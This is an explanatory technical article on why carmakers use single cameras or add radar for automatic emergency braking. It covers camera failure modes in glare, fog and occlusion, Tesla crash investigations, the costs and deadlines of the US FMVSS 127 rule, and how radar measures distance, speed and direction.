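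Tesla said at the time that its sensors had not picked out the white trailer against a bright sky. Nobody can check this, because the images investigators recovered from the car do not show the crash. The day was clear, with the sun high and behind the car, and the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 m. The system's design alone is enough to explain the failure to respond to the truck. On a test track, NHTSA found that a similar Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the dozen manufacturers the agency asked said it had designed its automatic emergency braking (AEB) for crossing traffic in models up to 2016.

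The crash is therefore poor evidence about whether one camera is enough. It shows that a second sensor adds little protection when its designers have tuned it to ignore the same hazard. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar, later crash in March 2019, when another Tesla went under the side of a crossing semitrailer at Delray Beach, Florida.

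Developers can add side views and overturned trucks to the training images, but they can't collect images of every object that might end up on a road. In *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, a November 2026 article in the German engineering weekly *VDI nachrichten*, Weißenberg wrote that neither Tesla's camera-only cars nor cars with many kinds of sensor reliably recognise unusual situations.

### Partly hidden pedestrians

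Gupta and Passerone (2026) report in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that neural-network detectors still had trouble with partly hidden objects in tests on KITTI. When a pedestrian is behind a parked car, the camera sees fewer of the features the network has learned, and the hidden part usually includes the feet.

Partial occlusion affects the estimated distance as well as the score. Suppose a person 1.7 m tall stands 20 m away and a parked car hides the lowest 0.9 m. If the network draws its box around only the visible part, the height method gives 42 m. The road-contact method, applied to the lower edge of that box, gives 80 m. Both errors make the system brake late. Developers can train a network to draw the box around the whole body, but it then has to estimate where the hidden feet are.

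Sometimes there isn't enough time to stop, whatever the network does. A person who walks into view 1.5 m from the car's path, moving at 1.5 m/s, is visible for one second before reaching it. To stop in time, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to start the braking sequence 1.4 seconds before impact.

### Darkness, glare, fog and dirt

A camera collects less light in the dark, so random noise makes up more of the image. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Headlights help only within their range, and a pedestrian in dark clothing reflects little of their light. For this reason, organisations that rate cars test pedestrian detection at night separately.

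Low sun, by contrast, turns part of the image pure white, which removes all detail there, and light scattered inside the lens lowers the contrast elsewhere. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) notes that a light source just outside the picture can also cause this glare, and that lens coatings reduce it without eliminating it. Fine scratches make the glare worse. Leaving a tunnel causes a related problem because the camera needs a moment to adjust its exposure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists sudden changes of light, glare and bad weather among the conditions to which cameras are inherently sensitive.

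Fog scatters light on its way to the camera and reduces contrast. The effect grows with distance, so the most distant vehicles disappear first, and a fast-moving car needs to recognise those. Dirt or snow on the lens or windscreen hides the same part of every frame, so confirming a detection over several frames doesn't help.

These conditions are especially dangerous when the software does not detect them. A blocked view of a busy road can produce the same empty list of objects as a clear view of an empty road. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas driving themselves slowly through snowy car parks hit parked vehicles. Snow blocked some or all of their forward cameras' view, and the software did not detect the blockage. Tesla has since updated the software to detect it.

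The same problem also occurs at higher speeds. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a camera-only driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) put the count at nine crashes by March 2026. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records contained further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

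Tesla's analysis found that an update to the software that detects when a camera's view is poor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has said that a new way of processing the raw sensor signal eliminates the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it. Nine crashes among 2.4 million cars do not show how often the cameras fail in glare or fog, and the agency had no comparable group of cars with radar. It also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

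The investigation is still open. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the system can detect an object and, separately, how far away it can classify one (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). If the car must classify an object before it will brake, the classification distance has to exceed the stopping distance.

### Flashing lights and pictures

Tesla cars with Autopilot on have hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. Feldman and colleagues tested whether the flashing lights might contribute to such crashes. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with blue and red emergency lights, and ran four widely used detectors on the video. The detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but the scores of three of them fluctuated when the lights were on, sometimes falling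 below 0.4. The researchers saw the effect with cameras from seven driver-assistance products, mainly in the dark.

Software that tracked the car from frame to frame did not solve the problem. This may be because such software needs repeated detections to confirm an object. If flashing lights reduce the share of frames with a detection from 90 to 40 percent, a rule requiring at least three detections in five frames confirms the car only 32 percent of the time. Existing programs for removing flare improved the pictures but did not improve detection much. The researchers therefore trained a copy of the detector on images of emergency lights and ran it alongside the original. This raised the average score by 0.20 for two of the detectors.

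The study does not explain the 16 crashes, because the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector and earlier investigations had identified driver distraction as a primary cause. But NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights.

A picture of an object causes the reverse error. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus has the same outline and texture as a real person. Gupta and Passerone describe how images of pedestrians or vehicles on electronic displays can make a car brake. People can also design patterns that make a network overlook an object, misidentify it or detect one that isn't there.

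Software can partly check whether a detected person is real by comparing two estimates of distance, one based on the person's height in the image and the other on where the person appears to touch the road. The estimates disagree for the person in the photograph, whose feet do not touch the road. But they also disagree for the pedestrian behind the parked car, so software that rejected every such detection would ignore real people.

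### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Software can decide whether to brake by checking whether the road is clear, without identifying what lies ahead. A free-space network marks the pixels that show drivable road. The software treats anything that interrupts them as a possible obstacle, so developers don't have to list objects such as mattresses or overturned trucks in advance.

Shadows, patches of new asphalt and road markings interrupt the road's appearance, just as obstacles do. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that finds regions a network cannot classify with confidence, then estimates their depth from the same image. The depth estimate helps separate real obstacles, which stand out from the road, from false detections, which lie flush with it. One setting suppresses false detections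 along the edges of the road, but increasing it too far also removes small obstacles near the edges. The depth check is also hard at long range. For a camera with a focal length of 740 pixels, an object 20 cm high is only 2.5 pixels tall at 60 m.

An occupancy network works in three dimensions. It divides the space around the car into small cubes, or voxels, and estimates whether each one is full or empty. Most such networks also assign a class to the full ones, but a voxel can count as full without a correct name. Researchers score the result by its overlap with the truth, called intersection over union, which *RayOcc* (2026) writes as

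$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of voxels correctly marked as full, *FP* the number wrongly marked as full and *FN* the number of full voxels missed.

On nuScenes, a collection of recordings from cars with six cameras, *FDR-Occ* (July 2026) reported a 72 percent overlap between predicted and actual occupied voxels when class was ignored. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the network would miss about 16 percent of the occupied voxels. Apart from the road surface, the individual classes scored much lower than 72 percent, and objects outside the named classes scored lowest.

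| Recordings | Cars or vehicles | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 54% | 30% | 14% |
| Waymo | 43% | 28% | 9% |

Five other camera-only networks that *Gau-Occ* (2026) lists for comparison show the same gap. They scored 12 to 15 percent on other objects and 54 to 62 percent on cars.

The low scores exaggerate the danger to some extent. If a network marks a fallen crate's voxels as occupied but labels them a barrier, they count as errors, although the car could still brake for the crate. A boundary that is off by one voxel also counts against the network. The class-free score of 72 percent, by contrast, understates the danger. *CGOcc* (2026) explains that this score merges all the occupied classes into one. Those classes include buildings, vegetation and the road surface, on which *FDR-Occ* scored 83 percent. A network could do well on all of these and still miss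 a tyre in the lane. Neither score measures how often the network misses an unnamed obstacle in the car's path, which is what a brake engineer would want to know.

The nuScenes test also has a limited range. It covers 40 m in each direction, in voxels 0.4 m wide, while a car needs 42 m to stop from 80 km/h and 86 m from 120 km/h. *RayOcc* used a version that reaches 50 m, with voxels of 0.5 m. These results are therefore weak evidence about detecting debris on a motorway, and since they come from six cameras, they do not apply directly to a car with one. Occupancy networks also depend on information about where the cameras are. When *FDR-Occ* withheld this information, the class-free overlap of three earlier networks fell from 66–70 percent to 33–55 percent, and that of its own network fell from 71 to 63 percent.

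Even a perfect occupancy network could not distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block that filled the same voxels, and only the block justifies an emergency stop at 120 km/h. Tesla's experience in car parks suggests that manufacturers will want both occupancy networks and networks that identify objects. After one of its cars failed to stop for a gate arm across a garage exit, the company added a more detailed occupancy network in February 2025. Nine months later, according to NHTSA, it improved the system again by adding object detections from a separate network.

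## Why manufacturers fit a single camera

Some manufacturers rely on a single camera, mainly because the car needs a forward camera for other tasks anyway. Software can use the same images for braking and cruise control, which saves the cost of a second sensor. However, a single camera can misjudge distance on a hill and fail to detect a vehicle in fog or glare.

### One sensor for several tasks

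A camera can read the number on a speed-limit sign, see the colour of a traffic light and detect painted lines, none of which radar can do. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies camera chips and software to many carmakers, stresses this in *Three Reasons Camera First ADAS Enables Scalable Automated Driving*, published in April 2026. It argues that roads are designed for human eyes, so a sensor that works like an eye picks up most of what a driver needs to know.

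Honda's early braking systems used radar alone and had difficulty detecting pedestrians, who reflect radio waves more weakly than vehicles do, according to Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*. Honda solved the problem by adding a camera. A manufacturer that wants one sensor to detect lanes, signs, vehicles and people will therefore choose a camera.

The camera is also well placed. It sits high behind the windscreen, where it stays dry and the wipers clean the glass in front of it. Radar usually sits lower and further forward. In the Honda system described by I-CAR, which trains collision repairers, the radar is behind the lower part of the front bumper, where even a minor collision can knock it out of position. A workshop then has to realign it.

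Even a single camera needs calibration, for instance after a workshop replaces the windscreen. But with two sensors, the manufacturer must also make sure that both give the same direction for the same object. If the radar is misaligned sideways by one degree, the software places an object 100 m away 1.7 m to the side of its true position. That is about half the width of a lane, enough for the software to match the radar's measurement to the wrong vehicle.

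A second sensor also needs power, a data connection and processing. When NHTSA consulted on its rule for automatic emergency braking (AEB), manufacturers warned that the electrical systems of existing cars might not cope with extra sensors and their data. According to NHTSA, a commenter discussing small manufacturers whose cars sit low said that a radar mounted close to the ground picks up more noise, and that the shape and material of the bumper can distort the apparent position of objects. Both problems could cause false alarms. These difficulties take real engineering work to solve, but the companies were asking for more time or lighter requirements, so they had a reason to emphasise them.

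If a car's only forward sensor fails, every function that depends on it stops. Manufacturers can accept this more easily in driver assistance than in a driverless car. If mud covers the camera and the software detects it, the car can switch the functions off and alert the driver, who is already responsible for driving. This reasoning does not hold when the software fails to detect the problem, as in the Tesla crashes in snow and glare.

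### Mobileye's argument against precise distance

Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist, founded Mobileye with Ziv Aviram in 1999, using technology they had developed at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 2000 he began visiting carmakers to persuade them that one camera and one chip could serve as a forward sensor. He described their reaction in *Mobileye on the Road*, a March 2017 article in Automotive Engineering. The carmakers said their radar could measure the distance to a target 100 m away to within 20 cm, and asked whether his camera could do the same. Shashua said it could not, but that human drivers can't judge distance that precisely either and don't need to.

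He was right that braking does not require 20 cm precision, since a car travelling at 120 km/h covers that distance in six thousandths of a second. But the camera's error is much larger. For the 740-pixel camera in the earlier examples, a one-pixel error at 100 m puts the distance estimate off by about 11 m, which the car covers in a third of a second.

Shashua named time to collision as one of the things a single camera could deliver. His case is stronger for time to collision than for adaptive cruise control, because adaptive cruise control requires a distance in metres and time to collision does not.

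At the time, the main alternative to radar was a stereo pair of cameras. Shashua and his engineers argued that one camera would be simpler and cheaper. By 2017, about 15 million vehicles had Mobileye's chips. Carmakers had therefore accepted the camera, but not necessarily as the only sensor. The Tesla that drove under a semitrailer in Florida in 2016, for example, had both a Mobileye processor and a radar.

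Mobileye's current chip for basic driver assistance, the EyeQ6L, has 4.5 times the computing power of its previous high-volume chip at half the size, according to SAE Media's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System*. The company says it tested the technology over about 11 million km of driving. It describes the rates of misses and false alarms as low but gives no figures.

Driving of this kind reveals false alarms better than it reveals misses. At the rate of full-force automatic braking that Flannagan and colleagues recorded, 11 million km would include about four such events, too few to measure how often a system misses a real emergency. Mobileye is therefore building a separate collection of thousands of scenarios based on the US test procedures. These should help its system pass the tests, but they reveal less about hazards the tests leave out.

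Mobileye does not recommend a single camera for every system. Its Surround ADAS product adds rear and parking cameras, and SuperVision, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in some conditions, uses 11 cameras. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), Shimon Solodkin, the company's product director for AEB, said that lidar and imaging radar, which has finer resolution than ordinary radar, become more relevant when drivers no longer have to watch the road. Mobileye was preparing to sell its own imaging radar. The company therefore has a commercial interest in selling both a cheap single-camera product for ordinary cars and additional sensors for expensive ones.

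### Honda removes the radar, then adds five

Honda announced its driver-assistance package, Honda Sensing, in 2014. The first version combined a radar behind the grille with one camera at the top of the windscreen. For the 11th-generation Civic, launched in 2021, Honda replaced both with a single camera and a faster processor. Honda Cars Philippines' *Safer Drives with the Honda SENSING* confirms that the new version has no radar.

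Honda says that the new camera covers a wider field than the old radar and camera together, and that the system identifies pedestrians more quickly and accurately. With a wider view, the camera can see people and vehicles approaching from the side earlier. But a wider view also spreads the pixels over a larger area, which makes distance estimates less accurate unless the image chip has more pixels.

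By Honda's own account, its new single-camera system can outperform its older system with two sensors. But Honda also changed the camera, processor and software when it removed the radar, so the comparison does not show how the new system would perform with a radar added.

Honda sold cars with either sensor set under the name "Honda Sensing", so the name doesn't show which sensors a car has. Anyone comparing the two sets' crash records has to check each car's model and year.

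Honda has also moved in the opposite direction with Honda Sensing 360, a more advanced version that keeps the front camera and adds five radars, one at the front and one at each corner. In December 2022 the company announced that it would try to fit this version to all new models in its major markets by 2030 (Honda, 2022). The corner radars mainly cover the sides and rear, but the front radar gives the car a second way to detect a vehicle ahead.

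Honda used a single camera to improve its basic package without a radar, but it did not conclude that radar had become useless. Its next-generation technology, which it is developing to let drivers take their eyes off the road, also includes lidar.

### What a second sensor costs

Manufacturers rarely publish what they pay for sensors, but NHTSA's cost estimate for the US braking rule includes an indirect figure for radar. When the agency proposed the rule in 2023, it assumed that manufacturers could comply by improving their software. Commenters objected that some cars would need more hardware, so in 2024 NHTSA added the cost of a radar for 5 percent of new vehicles.

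GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, puts the average cost of the rule at around $23 per vehicle. Dividing the total cost by this average gives about 15.4 million vehicles a year, and 5 percent of those is 770,000. Dividing the total by 770,000 gives a cost of about $460 per affected vehicle.

| | Share of new vehicles | Cost per year | Cost per affected vehicle |
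|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 100% | $282.20 million | about $18 |
| Added radar | 5% | $71.86 million | about $93 |
| Total | 100% | $354.06 million | about $23 |

The $93 figure is in 2020 dollars and is approximate because the $23 average is rounded. It is an average used in a government estimate, not a supplier's price. A manufacturer's actual cost also depends on whether its cars already have the wiring and a suitable place for the radar.

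Lidar costs more, although its price has fallen quickly. In January 2025, the interviewer for Driving Vision News expected American and European suppliers to charge close to $500 per unit by the time manufacturers had to meet the US rule, and Chinese suppliers to charge about half that. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai had already announced a 2025 model for under $200. At these prices, one lidar costs between two and five times as much as the radar in NHTSA's estimate.

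If a car already needs a forward camera for lane keeping, using it for other functions adds almost no cost, though the manufacturer may still pay for a better camera or a faster chip. A radar can therefore look expensive at $93. A company that builds a million cars a year would spend $93 million annually on radars, for functions that its customers may believe they already have.

A radar's value to society is a different calculation. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at $11.6 million, so to justify their cost of $93 million, radars on a million cars would have to prevent about eight deaths, or an equivalent number of injuries, over the life of those cars. Based on NHTSA's figures, the whole braking rule saves the equivalent of 34 to 42 lives per million cars, so a radar would have to add about a fifth to a quarter of the rule's entire benefit. That would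 be difficult on a car whose single camera already performs well, but much easier on one whose camera often misses pedestrians at night, provided that the radar detected them.

The manufacturer pays for the radar, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the car, so its calculation differs from society's. NHTSA raised this problem for pedestrian protection in general, noting that buyers' demand might not spread it as quickly as features that protect the occupants. Regulation can change the manufacturer's decision by requiring a level of performance that the cheaper system cannot reach.

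### The US rule names no sensor

NHTSA's rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, requires AEB on all new cars and light trucks. In tests, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, and must avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Outside the tests, AEB must operate at up to 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians.

The standard does not require any particular kind of sensor. A Mobileye spokesperson told SAE Media that the company was confident of meeting the standard with one front camera and the EyeQ6L chip. Carmakers could add other sensors.

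Solodkin was somewhat more cautious in January 2025. He said that Mobileye's "current assumption" was that a single camera performed very well against the standard, but that compliance depended largely on the design of the whole car, including its headlamps. In his view, a camera that detects an object 40 m away at night gives AEB enough time to work.

On a dry road, a car travelling at 73 km/h can stop in time if the camera detects an obstacle at 40 m. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 36 m. If a slippery road limits braking to 4 m/s², it needs about 62 m, and detection at 40 m comes too late to prevent a collision. A carmaker that saves $93 by leaving out radar may also have to spend some of it on better headlamps for the camera, and US regulations limit how bright low beams can be.

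In its cost estimate, NHTSA in effect assumed that cars with a single camera would need a second sensor to comply, which Mobileye denies. The agency estimated that 5 percent of cars have single-camera systems and included the cost of a radar for each. It based that figure on the share of such systems in its test data and in manufacturers' reports, and on a discussion with Bosch, a major supplier of both radars and cameras.

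The matter is unsettled. NHTSA's assumption concerned the cars on sale at the time of its estimate, while Mobileye was describing a newer chip. Mobileye had also been less confident about the timetable during the consultation. Bosch recommended introducing the requirements in stages, because speeds up to 60 km/h were achievable but higher speeds needed more testing. NHTSA records that Mobileye suggested a similar approach.

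A single-camera car that passes every test might still perform badly in conditions the standard does not cover. NHTSA requires AEB to meet the standard only in the environmental conditions of the track tests, so a manufacturer does not have to prove that its camera works in thick fog or heavy snow. In 2019, 72 percent of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles happened in clear weather and another 14 percent under cloud, so bad weather accounts for at most about one in seven. Darkness is a much larger problem, at least for pedestrians, since 77 percent of the crashes that killed one happened in the dark. This is why the night tests matter so much to the case for a single camera.

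### A deadline under dispute

Manufacturers currently have to comply with FMVSS 127 by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the industry has fought the standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider it in June 2024. That November, NHTSA clarified some details but rejected the other requests. The Alliance went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025, while the Trump administration reviews the standard.

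On 23 March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a two-year extension, which NHTSA proposed on 24 November 2026. The new deadline would be 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers and 2032 for small ones. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal, even though the agency wrote in the title of its press release that the department "extends" the mandate. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days after its official publication.

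NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars, AEB did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. If NHTSA's earlier estimate is still roughly right, only about one new car in twenty relies on a single camera, so cars with two kinds of sensor probably had trouble too. The results therefore should not be used to judge single cameras.

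In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The delay would give manufacturers of single-camera cars more time before they have to show that one camera is enough or pay for another sensor.

### European rules favour a camera

The European Union requires several functions that are easiest to provide with a camera. One is intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit and warns when the car exceeds it. Others keep the car in its lane. According to Mobileye's *Tackling Global Regulations and Safety Standards*, manufacturers of low-cost cars for Europe need to fit a front camera to comply.

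Mobileye has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for functions that depend on signs and lane lines. It also says its speed-assistance software was the first to meet the European requirements with a camera alone, and that carmakers can install it as an update. A European manufacturer therefore has to buy the camera before it decides how to measure distance for braking.

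Europe's braking requirement is easier to meet than the American one. European cars follow United Nations Regulation 152, which sets performance requirements without specifying a type of sensor and requires AEB to operate at up to 60 km/h. During the US consultation, the Alliance and Nissan told NHTSA that manufacturers could comply sooner if the agency aligned its standard with this regulation.

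The difference in speed matters for a single camera because a faster car must start braking farther away, where the camera's distance estimates are less accurate. On a dry road, a car needs 26 m to stop from 60 km/h and 62 m from 100 km/h. For the 740-pixel camera, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by less than 1 m at 26 m, but by more than 4 m at 62 m. A single-camera system can therefore meet the European minimum and still have trouble in the American tests. Consumer ratings such as Euro NCAP add further tests, which give manufacturers a reason to exceed the legal minimum.

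### Tesla drops radar, and other companies keep it

Tesla is the best-known manufacturer to remove sensors, but its camera-only cars have several cameras, not one. Overlapping views from different positions give the software information that one camera cannot provide. In May 2021 the company began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. In October 2022 it also began removing the ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure short distances, mainly for parking.

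Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that because people drive with their eyes and brains, cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. He has also argued that radar makes the combined system worse when it disagrees with the cameras, but whether it does depends on how the software combines the signals.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision until 2022, gave a more practical reason. The company has to buy each kind of sensor, calibrate it and write software for it, then repeat the work whenever the part changes. Engineers who do this have less time to improve the cameras. The argument also applies to a manufacturer that fits one camera, and by this reasoning $93 probably understates the real cost of a radar.

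Tesla removed radar and ultrasonic sensors from its cars before its software could fully replace them, so some features were temporarily limited or missing. On the first cars without radar, the company limited lane centering to 75 mph and increased the minimum following distance. The first cars without ultrasonic sensors lacked some parking functions until Tesla had written replacements that used the cameras.

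Tesla has a strong financial interest in relying on cameras alone. It has sold millions of cars on the promise that cameras and software updates will be enough, and bringing back other sensors would raise doubts about whether those cars can fulfil that promise.

Companies that use more kinds of sensor have commercial interests too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar, competes with Tesla for passengers. Huawei, which supplies driver-assistance systems to Chinese carmakers, also makes lidar. Their use of extra sensors is weak evidence that an ordinary car needs them, especially in Waymo's case. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake when the system misses a hazard, and its operator can spread the cost of the sensors over many paid trips.

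General Motors chooses different sensors depending on whether the driver must watch the road. Its existing hands-free system, Super Cruise, requires the driver to keep watching, and the cars that have it carry cameras and radar but no lidar. In October 2025 the company announced a system for 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road and will use lidar as well as cameras and radar.

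## What radar adds

A forward radar measures distance and closing speed, both of which a single camera has to infer from its image. Radar transmits its own radio waves, so it doesn't need daylight or headlights. It is much worse than a camera at measuring direction, so it has difficulty with stopped vehicles.

### Distance from a difference in frequency

Car radars transmit at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. A radio wave takes 0.4 microseconds to reach a van 60 m ahead and return. Most car radars convert this delay into a frequency instead of timing it directly (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *4D Millimeter-Wave Radar in Autonomous Driving*).

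The radar sends out a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises at a steady rate. Suppose it rises by 1 GHz in 20 microseconds. By the time the van's echo returns, the transmitter's frequency is 20 MHz higher than the echo's. The radar mixes the two signals, and the mixture oscillates at the difference between them, called the beat frequency. If the chirp rises at a rate *S* and *c* is the speed of light, an object at distance *R* produces the beat frequency

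$$f_b = S\,\frac{2R}{c} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad R = \frac{c\,f_b}{2S}$$

A van at 30 m would produce a beat frequency of 10 MHz. With several objects in view, the mixed signal contains several beat frequencies. Software separates them with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies.

During a chirp of duration *T*<sub>c</sub>, the transform can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least about 1/*T*<sub>c</sub>. This sets the range resolution, the smallest difference in distance at which the radar can tell two objects apart:

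$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2\,S\,T_c} = \frac{c}{2B}$$

Here *B* is the bandwidth, the total rise in frequency during the chirp. A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives a resolution of 15 cm, and 4 GHz gives 3.75 cm, the figure in *MIMO-SAR* (2021). The resolution is the same at every distance, whereas a camera's error grows with distance.

### Closing speed from the Doppler shift

To measure speed, the radar compares the echoes of successive chirps. Suppose the van is getting closer at 20 m/s. In the 20 microseconds between two chirps, the gap shrinks by 0.4 mm, so the wave's path there and back shortens by 0.8 mm. That is about a fifth of a wavelength, and the echo's phase (its position within the wave's cycle) moves by a fifth of a cycle. The steady movement of the phase from chirp to chirp is the Doppler shift. A second Fourier transform, across the chirps, measures its frequency:

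$$f_D = \frac{2v}{\lambda} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad v = \frac{\lambda f_D}{2}$$

where λ is the wavelength. At 20 m/s the shift is about 10 kHz. If the radar collects chirps for a time *T*, it can separate two speeds that differ by

$$\Delta v = \frac{\lambda}{2T}$$

A thousand chirps take 20 milliseconds and give a velocity resolution of about 0.1 m/s. Actual radars are often somewhat coarser. *SAFERad* (2025) gives about 0.25 m/s for most automotive radars, and the radar used for the recordings in *CARRADA Dataset* (2020) resolves 0.42 m/s.

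These figures describe how well the radar separates two objects. It can usually measure a single strong echo more precisely. Even if its errors were as large as the resolution, 15 cm and 0.25 m/s, they would shift the estimated time to collision by less than 0.05 seconds for a car 58 m away and closing at 20 m/s, where the true value is 2.9 seconds. The radar needs a fiftieth of a second to get a usable estimate for this car, while the camera needed half a second of smoothing.

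### What the software no longer has to assume

None of these formulas uses the object's width or type, the camera's height or the slope of the road. The radar therefore does not overestimate the distance to a motorcycle that the camera's software has labelled a car, or to a van on a slight climb. Adaptive cruise control benefits most, because it has to hold a gap in metres.

However, radar measures the distance to whatever surface reflects the wave, which is not always the rear of the vehicle. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes echoes from the underside of a car that make it seem farther away. With a flat trailer, the measured point can jump from the back of the trailer to the driver's cab. When the road ahead rises or falls, or the car pitches under braking, the vehicle in front can drop out of the radar's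 narrow vertical field of view.

The Doppler shift also depends only on motion along the line between the radar and the object. The motion of a pedestrian or semitrailer crossing the road at a right angle adds almost nothing to it. The software has to work out sideways motion by tracking the object's position over time, which requires measuring its angle.

### Why direction is the weak point

The radar has a row of antennas. An echo from the left reaches the leftmost antenna slightly before the others, and the phase differences along the row reveal the angle. The wider the row, or aperture, the smaller the angle at which the radar can separate two objects. For an aperture *D* of 10 cm,

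$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{\lambda}{D} = \frac{3.9\ \text{mm}}{100\ \text{mm}} = 0.039\ \text{rad} \approx 2.2^\circ$$

At 100 m this angle spans 3.9 m, slightly more than the width of a motorway lane. *Performance Analysis of Automotive SAR With Radar Based Motion Estimation* (Bialer and Tirer, 2022) gives a smaller angle, about 1 degree, for the best radars of this size. The difference may come from using several transmitting antennas. Each transmitter-receiver pair acts as one virtual antenna, and the row of virtual antennas can be nearly twice as wide as the physical one. Cheap radars are far worse. *MIMO-SAR* reports 15 degrees for a common chip with two transmitters and four receivers.

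| Sensor | Smallest angle | Width at 42 m | Width at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar chip with 8 virtual antennas | 15° | 11 m | 26 m |
| 10 cm aperture, from the formula | 2.2° | 1.6 m | 3.9 m |
| Best 10 cm radars, from Bialer and Tirer | 1° | 0.7 m | 1.7 m |
| One pixel of the 740-pixel camera | 0.08° | 0.06 m | 0.14 m |

This matters less in moving traffic than the table suggests. If two cars side by side differ in speed by half a metre per second, the radar separates them by their Doppler shifts and can then find a direction for each. It has difficulty separating objects at the same distance and speed. Scholtes and Eckstein note that two cars driving abreast can appear as one, and that a car in the next lane can seem to be straight ahead.

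Synthetic aperture radar uses the car's motion in place of a wider antenna. Software combines echoes received at successive positions along the road as if they came from one long row of antennas. This sharpens the radar's image of parked cars and kerbs beside the road but, like the camera's parallax, adds almost nothing straight ahead.

### Stopped cars, bridges and drain covers

When a car drives at speed *v*, a stationary object at an angle θ from its direction of travel gets closer at *v* cos θ. *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this relation to classify echoes that fit it as coming from stationary objects and the rest as coming from moving ones. This test alone does not distinguish a stopped van from a bridge, a road sign or a drain cover, because they are all stationary.

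When a car travels at 120 km/h towards a bridge 100 m ahead and 5 m above its radar, the bridge gets closer only 0.04 m/s more slowly than a stopped car beneath it. None of the radars described above can detect that difference. A conventional radar also cannot measure height, because its antennas form a horizontal row, according to *RadarXFormer* (2026). It therefore measures the same distance, speed and direction for the bridge and the stopped car, and the software cannot tell them apart.

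A system that braked for every echo from a stationary object would brake for many bridges. According to Scholtes and Eckstein, radar detects stationary objects well, contrary to common belief, but the software often discards the echoes to prevent false braking, especially if the object has not moved since it came into view. The system usually keeps tracking a car that brakes to a halt in front of the radar, but it may never start tracking a van that was already standing there.

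Some owner's manuals describe the effect. According to Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, if the vehicle ahead moves aside at more than about 30 km/h and reveals a stationary one, cruise control ignores the stationary one. Having radar does not guarantee braking at high speed. In two fatal night-time crashes described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, Fords with cameras and radar hit stationary vehicles.

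Manufacturers can let a car brake for a stationary radar echo if a camera recognises a vehicle in the same place. The radar then measures the distance much more accurately than the camera, but it is no longer an independent way to detect the vehicle. If glare hides the vehicle from the camera, the software discards the radar echo.

Filters that remove stationary objects can also remove moving ones. *RaMOD* (2026) points out that some much slower road users ahead of the car fall within the range of speeds that such a filter suppresses. For example, a car at 80 km/h approaches stationary objects within 45 degrees of its path at between 57 and 80 km/h. If a cyclist straight ahead rides in the same direction at 20 km/h, the car approaches the cyclist at 60 km/h, so a filter based on speed alone would discard the cyclist. A filter that also checks the angle would keep the cyclist, because the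 car would approach a stationary object straight ahead at 80 km/h.

False alarms persist despite the filters. Scholtes and Eckstein report that comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, searched its driving recordings for unnecessary automatic braking. Of the ten cases, two involved structures above the road, and two involved a plastic container and a metal plate lying on the road. Ten cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that the problem occurs in practice.

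### Weak echoes and ghost vehicles

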